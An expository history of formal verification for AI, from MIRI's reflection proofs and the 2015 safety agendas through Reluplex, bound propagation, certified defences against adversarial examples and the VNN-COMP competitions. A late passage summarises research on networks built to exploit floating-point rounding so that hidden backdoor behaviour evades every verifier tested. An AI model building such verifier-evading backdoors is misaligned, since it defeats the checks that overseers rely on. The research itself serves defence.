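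One example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. One safe design would require a proof that the new version is safe and check that the replacement mechanism is unchanged. The problem becomes much harder if an update may also change the replacement mechanism. Verifying the system then requires a reflection principle (a rule of the form "if φ is provable, then φ") that each new version can reuse.

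Fallenstein and Kumar distinguish "outer HOL", the logic in which they work, from "inner HOL", the copy of that logic that they reason about. Kumar and others had already proved that anything provable in inner HOL is true in every model of it. Fallenstein and Kumar constructed one such model and wrote a program that, for almost any statement, proves that the statement means the same in this model as in outer HOL. A proof of φ in inner HOL then shows that φ is true in the model, and hence that φ is true.

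Because of Gödel's theorem, outer HOL needs an extra assumption, which here is that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is an infinite size so large that the standard ways of building bigger sets cannot reach it from below. But inner HOL cannot include the same assumption, so the principle works only once.

To repeat it, they used model polymorphism, a technique from a MIRI report by Fallenstein and Soares, *Vingean Reflection* (2015). Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let LCA(t) mean that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. The system installs version v only if it receives a proof of

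for every t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v).

Suppose someone assumes LCA(t + 1) to show that the current version is safe for t + 1 updates. The reflection principle uses up one cardinal to turn the proof about v into the conclusion that v is safe for t updates, and installing v uses up one update. Because both numbers fall by one, v can apply the same test to its own successor. However, someone at the top level must assume LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that a still stronger assumption, the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, would justify this and is not uncommon in set theory.

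They wrote about 1,800 lines of code, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof script, to produce such reflection theorems automatically. They did not build the operating system or any other system that modifies itself. "Safe" was a placeholder, and their sample definition was merely that v is not equal to t + 1. In its blog post *New paper* (2015), MIRI reported that the work had exposed difficulties that were not obvious from the earlier theory. The most important came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets a single definition apply to many types of object.

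The next goal was to build toy agents inside HOL, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. In slides for a conference at Asilomar, California, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) called proofs about AI "premature" because its specifications were still unclear. They thought reflective reasoning was the only area where formal methods could help at that time. The Future of Life Institute (2019) later quoted Kumar as saying that the team had built "a lot of the requisite infrastructure" and better understood what a prototype agent would require. Kumar added that logical inductors might solve the self-reference problem instead.

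### The research priorities of 2015

An agenda that brought all these groups together came out of a January 2015 conference on the future of AI. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) drew on suggestions from the participants. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote it with Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the physicist Max Tegmark. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting the priorities. The paper divided the technical problem into four areas, each with near-term and long-term work.

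| Area | Aim | Near-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Prove that a system meets its formal requirements | Combine proofs about components | Verify systems that modify themselves |
| Validity | Avoid unwanted behaviour in a system that meets those requirements | Decide what good behaviour means in each application | Learn human preferences from behaviour |
| Security | Prevent manipulation by unauthorised parties | Remove exploitable software bugs | Build secure "containers" for AI systems |
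| Control | Keep meaningful human control during operation | Design handovers between automated vehicles and drivers | Design systems that do not resist being shut down |

Russell and colleagues wanted to apply formal methods to the design of an AI system as well as to the software it runs on. They pointed to seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. An AI agent could run on such software and consist of separate modules, such as a predictive model, a utility function and a learning component. Engineers would prove properties of each module and combine them into a guarantee for the whole agent. They acknowledged that nobody yet had the formal "algebra" needed to define and compare such designs.

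They also expected the environment to make verification difficult. Ordinary software runs on a machine whose behaviour is known, but a robot works in surroundings its designer only partly understands. One option, from Louise Dennis and co-authors, is to prove only that the robot acts correctly given the information it has. Learning makes verification harder still. Learning theory can bound the probability that a learned system's error exceeds a given size, but most available bounds covered unrealistically simple settings, and even there a useful guarantee needed impractically many examples.

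Russell and colleagues described a verification theorem as showing that if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ. Such a theorem can mislead if φ is false or ψ is wrong. Their example of a wrong ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which repeatedly dumps its dirt and cleans it up again. No proof can rule out this mistake, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against. Russell and colleagues also listed the Löbian obstacle as a long-term open problem in verification and cited MIRI's reports on it.

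Russell and colleagues cite an unusually broad range of work, including Weld and Etzioni's call to arms, three works on verifying neural networks, research by Rajeev Alur and André Platzer on systems that combine software with physical motion, and a chapter by Diana Spears, who had written about adaptive agents as Diana Gordon. These citations show that they knew the older work and considered it relevant, but not that anyone in machine learning went on to use the methods the agenda recommended.

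### What "Concrete Problems" said about formal verification

The following year, machine learning researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published their own agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper addresses accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and presents five problems "ready for experimentation today". Its running example is an office cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to work faster, cover up a mess instead of removing it, or put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while learning to clean.

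"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has one short paragraph, in its section on related efforts, on the cyber-physical systems community, which studies the security and safety of systems that interact with the physical world. It praises an "impressive and successful effort" to verify the US federal aircraft collision avoidance system, citing papers from Platzer's group, and mentions similar work on traffic control. It adds that this community had so far paid little attention to modern machine learning, for which it calls formal verification "often not feasible" without giving an argument or citation.

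Amodei and colleagues cite Weld and Etzioni in a list of earlier calls for work on safety. They say in one sentence that Weld and Etzioni had asked the community more than 20 years earlier to formalise Asimov's first law, and had dealt mainly with classical planning. They do not mention the dont-disturb and restore constraints there, although one of their own five problems was how to avoid side effects. They write that MIRI had worked at "a more philosophical level", without much application to modern machine learning.

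Although it expresses doubts about verification, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* draws on formal methods when it discusses systems that meet unfamiliar conditions. It suggests "machine learning with contracts", by analogy with software components that guarantee certain behaviour when stated conditions hold. The usual contract in machine learning guarantees good performance only if the data in use resemble the training data, which is hard to check and rarely true. For better contracts, the paper suggests reachability analysis, which ensures that a known cautious policy can always bring the system back to a safe region, and model repair, which alters a trained model so that it satisfies chosen safety properties.

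### Why alignment research turned to experiment

None of these works describes a failed attempt to verify a modern neural network, so they do not show that logic had been tried on learned systems and had failed. The remark about feasibility is consistent with such a failure, as are the logicians' own admissions that logical induction was impractical and proofs about AI premature. However, Amodei and colleagues do not cite any of the three works on verifying neural networks that Russell and colleagues had listed. MIRI's theorems concerned idealised reasoners, so they could not have failed on learned systems.

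The timing suggests instead that different people had arrived with different methods. Amodei and colleagues were machine learning researchers, and they chose problems they could run experiments on. MIRI also partly changed course, announcing in July 2016, in another post titled *New paper* (2016), that it would spend about half its time on a new machine learning agenda and the other half on the old one. It also promised "a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty", which was logical induction. MIRI was therefore turning towards machine learning while its logical work was going well. A likely reason is that it had chosen abstract foundations because nobody knew what form advanced AI would take, and by 2016 machine learning was a plausible candidate.

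Experiments also had an advantage when specifications were missing. A researcher can see that a cleaning robot has broken a vase without first defining every kind of damage, whereas formal verification requires a definition from the start. Testing was also more practical than proof for self-improvement. The Gödel machine, an older theoretical design, would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that modifies itself without such proofs and measures its progress on programming benchmarks. However, the pessimism of 2016 about neural networks came before verification researchers had made much effort to verify large ones.

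## The first verifiers for neural networks, 2010 to 2018

A few verification researchers had been working on small networks for years. Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, presented a program called NeVer that proves limits on a network's output. They believed nobody had tried this before, although Radosław Zakrzewski had published a method for simple networks in 2001. They took the word "repair", for correcting a learned system that misbehaves, from Diana Gordon's papers on adaptive agents. They could not use her methods, because her agents move among separate states while a neural network computes with continuous quantities.

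### A network with three hidden neurons

Pulina and Tacchella's test network predicted the position of an industrial robot's hand along one axis from the angles of its six joints. It had three hidden neurons and learned from 141 examples, all with positions between −0.35 and 0.35 metres. A prediction outside that range counted as unsafe. The network's typical error on unseen examples was 2.4 centimetres, which engineers would normally consider very good.

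The neurons used a smooth S-shaped curve instead of the ReLU. Exact reasoning about such curves is undecidable, so NeVer covers the curve with a staircase of boxes and uses a solver to check whether the resulting abstract network can exceed the limits. If it cannot, neither can the real network. If the solver finds a violation, NeVer runs the real network on the same input. If the real network also exceeds the limits, the violation is confirmed. Otherwise, the boxes were too coarse, and NeVer repeats the check with smaller ones.

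NeVer took about six seconds to prove that predictions stay within ±0.575 metres, and it found an input whose prediction falls outside ±0.55 metres. The proven range was about 64% wider than the one the engineers wanted. Retraining the network on the false alarms narrowed the proven range to ±0.45 metres. Narrower boxes made the checks more precise but much slower. One check took 0.13 seconds with the usual boxes, 30 seconds with boxes a tenth as wide, and 27 hours with boxes a hundredth as wide.

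Pulina and Tacchella then compared general-purpose solvers in *Challenging SMT solvers to verify neural networks* (2012). Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers search for values that meet a mixture of logical and arithmetic conditions. The largest networks that the solvers they tested could handle had 20 hidden neurons. The group's website, *Neural Verification*, lists no further publications for several years after that.

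The work drew little notice. When Lindsey Kuper of Intel Labs looked for research on verifying neural networks in 2016, this was the first relevant paper Kuper found in the verification literature. Kuper (2016), in *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, called the property "kind of boring", since an engineer can keep an output within limits by capping it. The position of a robot's hand can also be calculated from its joint angles by geometry, without any learning, and it was unclear what "safe" would mean for a network that classifies images. Russell and colleagues cited the paper in their 2015 agenda, but gave neural network verification only half a sentence. By July 2026 the University of Genoa's record of the paper showed 222 citations in the Scopus database, about a sixth as many as the best-known verifier of 2017.

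### Adversarial examples and local robustness

Machine learning researchers supplied a more interesting property. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested the common assumption that a good image classifier gives the same answer after a tiny change to the image. For a classifier f and an image x made up of m numbers between 0 and 1, they looked for the smallest change r that produces a chosen wrong label l:

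minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m,

where ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length of r. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they used a standard optimisation method to find approximate solutions. It succeeded on every image they tried in every network they studied, with changes that people could hardly see. The well-known classifier AlexNet labelled a whole series of altered photographs "ostrich".

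Szegedy and colleagues called these images adversarial examples. One network still recognised about half of a set of handwritten digits under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it got none of the adversarial ones right. Many adversarial examples also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. *Safety verification for deep neural networks* (Kwiatkowska, 2018) later showed a red traffic light that a network classified as green after a change to one pixel.

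Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly, so thousands of tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in the output. They used this explanation to design a much faster attack, then trained networks on the images it produced. This adversarial training became a standard defence. But a network that withstands one attack may fail against another. Verifiers are designed to prove that no adversarial examples exist, which no number of failed attacks can do.

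The property to prove is local robustness. In the definition of Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, a network is δ-locally-robust at an input x if

for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, the network gives x′ the same label as x.

Here ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest change to any single input number. If δ is 0.1, all the pixels may change at once, each by up to 0.1. The definition relies only on the judgement that a very small change does not turn a cat into something else, so it needs no description of a cat. A network can satisfy it even when the original label is wrong, and it covers only inputs near one chosen input. Katz and colleagues also defined a global version, in which any two inputs within δ of each other must produce outputs within ε of each other. Checking this requires analysing two copies of the network together, which they managed only for small networks.

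Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, observe that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the property concerns inputs that are in no data set. They and Kwiatkowska both trace robustness as a specification to Szegedy and colleagues, so verification researchers clearly borrowed it from machine learning, though they might have arrived at it anyway. As Kuper understood it, Pulina and Tacchella's follow-up work already used "local safety", meaning that inputs close to a training example must give outputs close to that example's output. That work appeared before anyone had published an adversarial example for a deep network, and it attracted little attention.

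Two methods from 2016 show how hard the new property was to verify. Osbert Bastani and co-authors considered only regions small enough that no ReLU switches between passing its input through and returning zero, so the network is linear there. Xiaowei Huang, Marta Kwiatkowska and co-authors replaced the region with a finite set of points and searched those points layer by layer. Their tool could work on a large image classifier, but in one example it explored only 20,000 of about 3 million dimensions. Katz and colleagues pointed out that such a proof also depends on the assumption that nothing goes wrong between the points.

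### How Reluplex works

Katz and colleagues at Stanford University built Reluplex to give exact answers for whole regions of inputs. The program searches a region for a counterexample to a property, and if there is none, the property holds throughout that region.

Most of a ReLU network is easy to describe with linear equations. Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the output

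y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 3. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output. Here the inputs are a = x₁ − x₂ and b = x₁ + x₂, and the outputs are a⁺ and b⁺, so y = a⁺ + b⁺. These equations are linear, and so are the limits on x₁ and x₂ and the condition y > 3 that a counterexample must meet. The only nonlinear constraints are a⁺ = ReLU(a) and b⁺ = ReLU(b).

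The obvious way to deal with the ReLUs is to consider each combination of cases separately, since a ReLU is linear once the sign of its input is known:

| Sign of x₁ − x₂ | Sign of x₁ + x₂ | y equals | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or zero | Positive or zero | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Positive or zero | Negative or zero | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Negative or zero | Positive or zero | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Negative or zero | Negative or zero | 0 | 0 |

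The maximum is 2, so the property holds. But a network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

Reluplex avoids most of these cases by putting off the decision about each ReLU. It extends the simplex method, an algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex starts with values that may be outside their limits and corrects them one at a time while keeping the equations true. Reluplex also lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), checking whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1.

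1. All values start at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of what comes out of the two ReLUs, so Reluplex raises the first of these values to 0.5.
3. The first ReLU now has 0 going in and 0.5 coming out, which is impossible. Reluplex raises the value going in to 0.5.
4. That value equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The value going into the second ReLU becomes −0.5, which agrees with the 0 coming out.

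Every condition now holds, and Reluplex has found the solution x = 0.5 without splitting any ReLU into cases. If it has to correct the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem in two, one part for each case. It also keeps tightening the limits on all the variables. If these show that a ReLU's input can never be negative, for instance, that ReLU needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others. When a branch leads to a contradiction, Reluplex identifies which earlier choice of case caused it and discards everything that followed from that choice.

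Katz and colleagues proved this procedure sound and complete, but the proof does not fully cover their program, which uses floating-point arithmetic. Floating-point arithmetic rounds numbers, but exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. The program measures the accumulated error and resets its equations when the error grows too large. They acknowledged that this increases confidence but does not ensure soundness.

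Nor can clever splitting remove the underlying difficulty, since they also proved that the problem is NP-complete. Their proof turns a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

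1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − r)))

equals 1 when this clause is true and 0 when it is false. A network can compute one such expression for each of n clauses and add them up. Its output can reach n only if some choice satisfies every clause. (A few extra ReLUs force each input to be close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known algorithm can do. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, because one only has to run the network on it.

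### The ACAS Xu networks

The main test was on ACAS Xu, a system under development to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It looked up the best manoeuvre in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a problem because certified aircraft hardware has limited memory. As an experiment, engineers had replaced the table with 45 neural networks that took up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has six hidden layers with a total of 300 ReLUs. Its five inputs are the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five recommendations, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. There is a separate network for each combination of the previous recommendation and the time left before the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

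Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can cover every possible input to a network. Existing solvers were little help. On eight simple test questions with a limit of four hours each, two SMT solvers answered none, two others answered two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. Katz and colleagues then checked ten more realistic properties, including these:

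| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| In a similar situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network never recommends "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 8 hours |
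| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network recommends "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the network never recommends a strong turn | No answer in time for the 1 network tested | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last recommendation was "weak left", the network repeats it or recommends "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

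The two false properties had different causes. In the last row, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, and the team planned to retrain the network. In the second row, the team decided that the 35 networks were behaving acceptably. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous recommendation, so "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away. Reluplex had helped the team discover that the specification was wrong.

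Katz and colleagues also tested the local robustness of one network at five inputs. At one, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 but about four hours for δ = 0.1. At another, the network was robust for δ = 0.025 but not for δ = 0.05.

All these results concern the network's recommendations and do not show that an aircraft following them will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work by Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and co-authors, who had analysed the table-based system to find the situations in which collisions cannot occur. Reluplex verified networks an order of magnitude larger than any before, eight months after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had doubted that such verification was feasible. Leading image classifiers were still far beyond what it could verify, so the doubt remained justified for most of the systems machine learning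 researchers cared about.

The Reluplex paper, by Katz and colleagues, cites both Pulina and Tacchella and the early papers on adversarial examples. Its acknowledgements include Kuper and a grant from Intel. Kuper explained in *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* (2017) that the Intel group was sponsoring the Stanford team and working with it. The Reluplex paper quickly became a standard reference and had 1,327 Scopus citations by April 2026.

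### Abstract interpretation and bound propagation

Other researchers gave up completeness for speed. Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, describes the usual approach, which starts with all the inputs in a region and calculates limits on each layer's output from the limits on the layer before. The network is robust in that region if the final limits allow only one label, but if they allow several, the method cannot determine whether it is robust.

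The simplest version keeps one interval for each value. In the example with two inputs, x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU produces at most 2 and y is at most 4. This bound is sound but too loose to prove that y is at most 3, as the table of four cases did. The two ReLUs share their inputs and cannot both reach 2 at once, since the first does so only when x₂ is −1 and the second only when x₂ is 1. Interval arithmetic does not track this dependence, so it adds the two maxima.

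In 2018 Timon Gehr, Martin Vechev and co-authors at ETH Zurich published AI2, whose name stands for both "abstract interpretation" and "artificial intelligence". It could represent the possible values in a layer as a zonotope, a shape that records how several values depend on the same underlying quantities. AI2 could analyze convolutional networks, the standard type for images, that were too large for Reluplex. Pulina and Tacchella's boxes were also a form of abstract interpretation, but AI2 applied it to networks that people might use to classify images.

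Machine learning researchers developed very similar methods under the name of bound propagation. Fast-Lin, which Tsui-Wei Weng and co-authors published in 2018, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the value z going in lies between −2 and 2, then ReLU(z) is at most z/2 + 1. Applying this to both ReLUs in the example gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

Now x₂ cancels out, and the bound is just tight enough to prove the property. It is too loose to prove that y is at most 2.5, although that is also true. On small networks for handwritten digits, Weng and co-authors compared their estimates of the smallest successful attack with exact answers from Reluplex. The estimates were too low by a factor of two to three, but Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster.

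### Certified defences from machine learning

By 2017 machine learning researchers had their own reason to want proofs, because others kept breaking the defences they proposed against adversarial examples. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), a survey that Pulina and Tacchella co-wrote, cites work by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showing that methods for detecting adversarial examples often failed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a given size can succeed. Reluplex had to verify a trained network without changing it, but the designers of certified defences could train a network to make the proof easier.

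In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2018), Eric Wong and Zico Kolter replaced each ReLU with the triangle formed by its graph and a straight line above it. All the outputs that a small region of inputs can produce then lie inside a convex shape, and a calculation similar to an ordinary training step bounds the worst of them. Training the network to improve this bound makes it both more robust and easier to certify. On handwritten digits, they proved that no attack changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could raise the test error above 5.8%. When the same network was trained in the ordinary way, their method could not guarantee a correct answer for any test image.

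In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang instead used semidefinite programming, a generalisation of linear programming, on networks with one hidden layer. For the same data and size of attack, they proved that the error could not exceed 35%.

Randomised smoothing works for much larger networks because it never examines their internal calculations. Mathias Lécuyer and co-authors proposed an early version in 2018, based on differential privacy, a technique for limiting what published statistics reveal about any one person. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter improved the guarantee in 2019. Their method adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top label has a probability p of more than one half, then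 no change with a Euclidean length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if σ is 0.5 and p is 84%, R is about 0.5. The program has to estimate p from a sample, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

Cohen and co-authors certified correct answers for 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against changes of length up to 0.5. No exact verifier could handle the networks they used. The guarantee is limited, though, because a typical input has about 150,000 numbers, and a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over them alters each by only 0.0013, about a third of the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can store.

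Over these years, machine learning and verification researchers began to cite each other. Szegedy and colleagues cited work on machine learning and computer vision, but none on verification. Katz and colleagues then cited them in the Reluplex paper, and the certified defences of 2018 cited Reluplex, mainly as an example of an exact method that was too slow. Wong and Kolter had a closer link to formal methods, noting that the verification researcher Rüdiger Ehlers had used the same kind of relaxation in a 2017 solver, as one step in a search through the ReLU cases. The mathematics of randomised smoothing came from privacy research and statistics. Few people were involved yet. Kwiatkowska described neural network verification as "Little studied" in a talk to verification researchers in September 2018, two years before the first annual competition for neural network verifiers.

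## Verification competitions and the limits they exposed, 2018 to 2026

After 2018, researchers published dozens of papers on neural network verification every year, and many introduced both a new tool and new test problems. It was hard to tell which tools were best, since developers could tune a tool to problems they had picked themselves. In 2020, researchers therefore started the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has taken place every year since.

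### The competition

Each question in the competition consists of a network, a precondition on its inputs, a postcondition on its outputs and a time limit. A tool has to prove that the property holds or find a counterexample. A set of related questions forms a benchmark.

Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, describe the first edition as a "friendly competition". Teams ran their tools on their own computers, which had anywhere from 4 to 40 processors, so nobody could compare the times. The organisers have since moved all the tools to rented machines of equal cost and introduced common file formats. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the latest edition, which was much larger:

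| | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 8 teams | 11 teams with 13 tools |
| Benchmarks | 5 | 24 in the main track, 6 in an extended track |
| Scoring | None | 10 points for a correct answer, −150 for a wrong one; the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 and the others a proportional share |
| Winner | None | α,β-CROWN |
| Parameters in the largest network | 855,600 | About 138 million |

In 2021 the organisers settled disagreements between tools by majority vote, which cannot prove that a result is correct. Since 2022, a tool that reports a property as false has had to supply a valid counterexample.

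α,β-CROWN, from a team now based mainly at the University of Illinois, won in 2021 and 2022. It won again in 2025, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight entrants, one of which withdrew. In 2026 it scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, scored 2,279. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had created it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It gave no incorrect answers in the main track, while eight of the other twelve tools gave at least one.

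Verification tools have clearly improved since Reluplex, which left some questions about the ACAS Xu networks unanswered. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question, although some of the gain comes from faster hardware.

α,β-CROWN answered 94% of the questions in the main track, but this does not mean that verification succeeds 94% of the time in practice. The organisers encourage people to propose questions that some tools can answer and others cannot. Many are also easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries a standard attack and then a standard bound, answered 46%.

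### Why branch-and-bound overtook earlier solvers

Branch-and-bound combines fast bounds like those of Fast-Lin with the case splitting of exact solvers. Consider again the small network with the output y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The true maximum of y is 2, but Fast-Lin's straight lines show only that y is at most 3. To prove that y is at most 2.5, a branch-and-bound verifier can split the problem:

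1. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, the first ReLU returns 0. The second returns at most 2, so y is at most 2 and this branch is finished.
2. If x₁ − x₂ is positive or zero, the first ReLU returns its input unchanged. The upper bound is still 3, so the verifier splits this branch again on the sign of x₁ + x₂.
3. In each of the two new branches the network is linear and y is at most 2, which completes the proof.

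The verifier finishes after three branches instead of the four needed to check every case separately. In a large network, finishing a branch early can eliminate an enormous number of cases, although the worst case is still exponential.

Calculating these bounds is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly, and a verifier can work on many branches at once. The simplex steps in Reluplex are harder to run in parallel because they depend on one another. Brix and colleagues report that all the teams used only ordinary processors in 2020, but that by 2022 the top three used branch-and-bound and graphics processors. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, came fifth of 12 in 2021 and seventh of 11 in 2022.

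The α in α,β-CROWN refers to a way of tightening the bounds. A ReLU's output is never below the line αz, where z is its input and α is any slope between 0 and 1. The program adjusts these slopes by gradient steps, much as in training a network. The β refers to a way of making the bounds account for the choices made at each split. CROWN is a 2018 method by Huan Zhang, Tsui-Wei Weng and co-authors that extended Fast-Lin, so the winning tool comes directly from machine learning research. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, adds a technique from formal methods called clause learning, which logic solvers use to avoid repeating combinations of choices that have already failed.

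### Real numbers and floating-point code

A proof that assumes exact real arithmetic can fail for a network that rounds its results. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find inputs that contradicted the results of two verifiers. Their examples started from synthetic inputs, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports an adversarial example for an unaltered test image, within the distance that was supposed to be safe.

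Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) explain in *No Soundness in the Real World* why more precise arithmetic in the verifier would not solve the problem. The result of a floating-point calculation can depend on the order of operations. With double precision and rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware can change the order between machines, or even between runs. A verifier that correctly bounds the exact result may therefore fail to bound the result a user gets.

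Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and use it to trigger hidden behavior. Such a network can behave well in exact arithmetic but give different answers on the machine an attacker is targeting. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. Because the attack requires designing the network for a particular machine, it does not show how often rounding would invalidate a proof about an honestly trained network. But a customer who gets a network from an untrusted supplier cannot rely on these verifiers to detect a backdoor.

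Rounding also complicates the judging of results. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that fell outside the stated limits by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted a slightly different version of it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but tools that proved the property lose none. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the verdict in borderline cases still depends on the software that runs the network.

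One remedy is to verify the code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 pieces of C code with known answers for testing software verifiers, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. Researchers are also developing verifiers that produce proofs for a separate program to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a method that makes such proofs 37% to 82% smaller but adds 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. The competition's organisers hope to require proofs eventually. Checking them would catch bugs in verifiers, but a proof about real numbers would not cover the rounding on a user's machine.

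### Robustness around single inputs

Going by their descriptions, 11 of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 main track are about small changes to particular inputs, and these contain about two thirds of the questions. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a specification should cover the inputs a network will meet in use, but that there is usually no mathematical definition of, say, all realistic photographs of traffic signs. Researchers therefore use small regions around examples from a data set. The resulting proofs do little to show whether the network does what its designers intended.

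Training for provable robustness also makes networks less accurate. In one benchmark based on a standard set of small photographs, a network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value classified 84% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 57% for a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255.

The safeNLP benchmark comes closer to a question about intent. It uses two small networks, one for recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human and one for medical queries. A language model converts each sentence into numbers, which the small network classifies. The verifier must prove that the network gives the right label to every point in a box containing the numbers for many rewordings of one sentence. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. However, a point in the box may not correspond to any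 sentence, and the proofs do not cover the language model that produces the numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch between real objects and their numerical representations the "embedding gap".

Other benchmarks test whether a controller keeps a physical system safe, starting from any state in a wide range, which is much closer to what an engineer wants to know. In one, cersyve, the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, and each network also had to include a model of the physical system.

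### The language of specifications

Engineers also have trouble writing down the properties they can define. The competition's original specification language, VNN-LIB, was a small subset of a language for logic solvers. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. The language could refer to only one network at a time, so it could not express that two networks must agree. Users had to describe the counterexample instead of the property they wanted. The language also had no formal definition, so nobody could prove that a tool interpreted it correctly. The standard format for the networks has a similar weakness, since its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image classifiers, in a single sentence without a mathematical definition.

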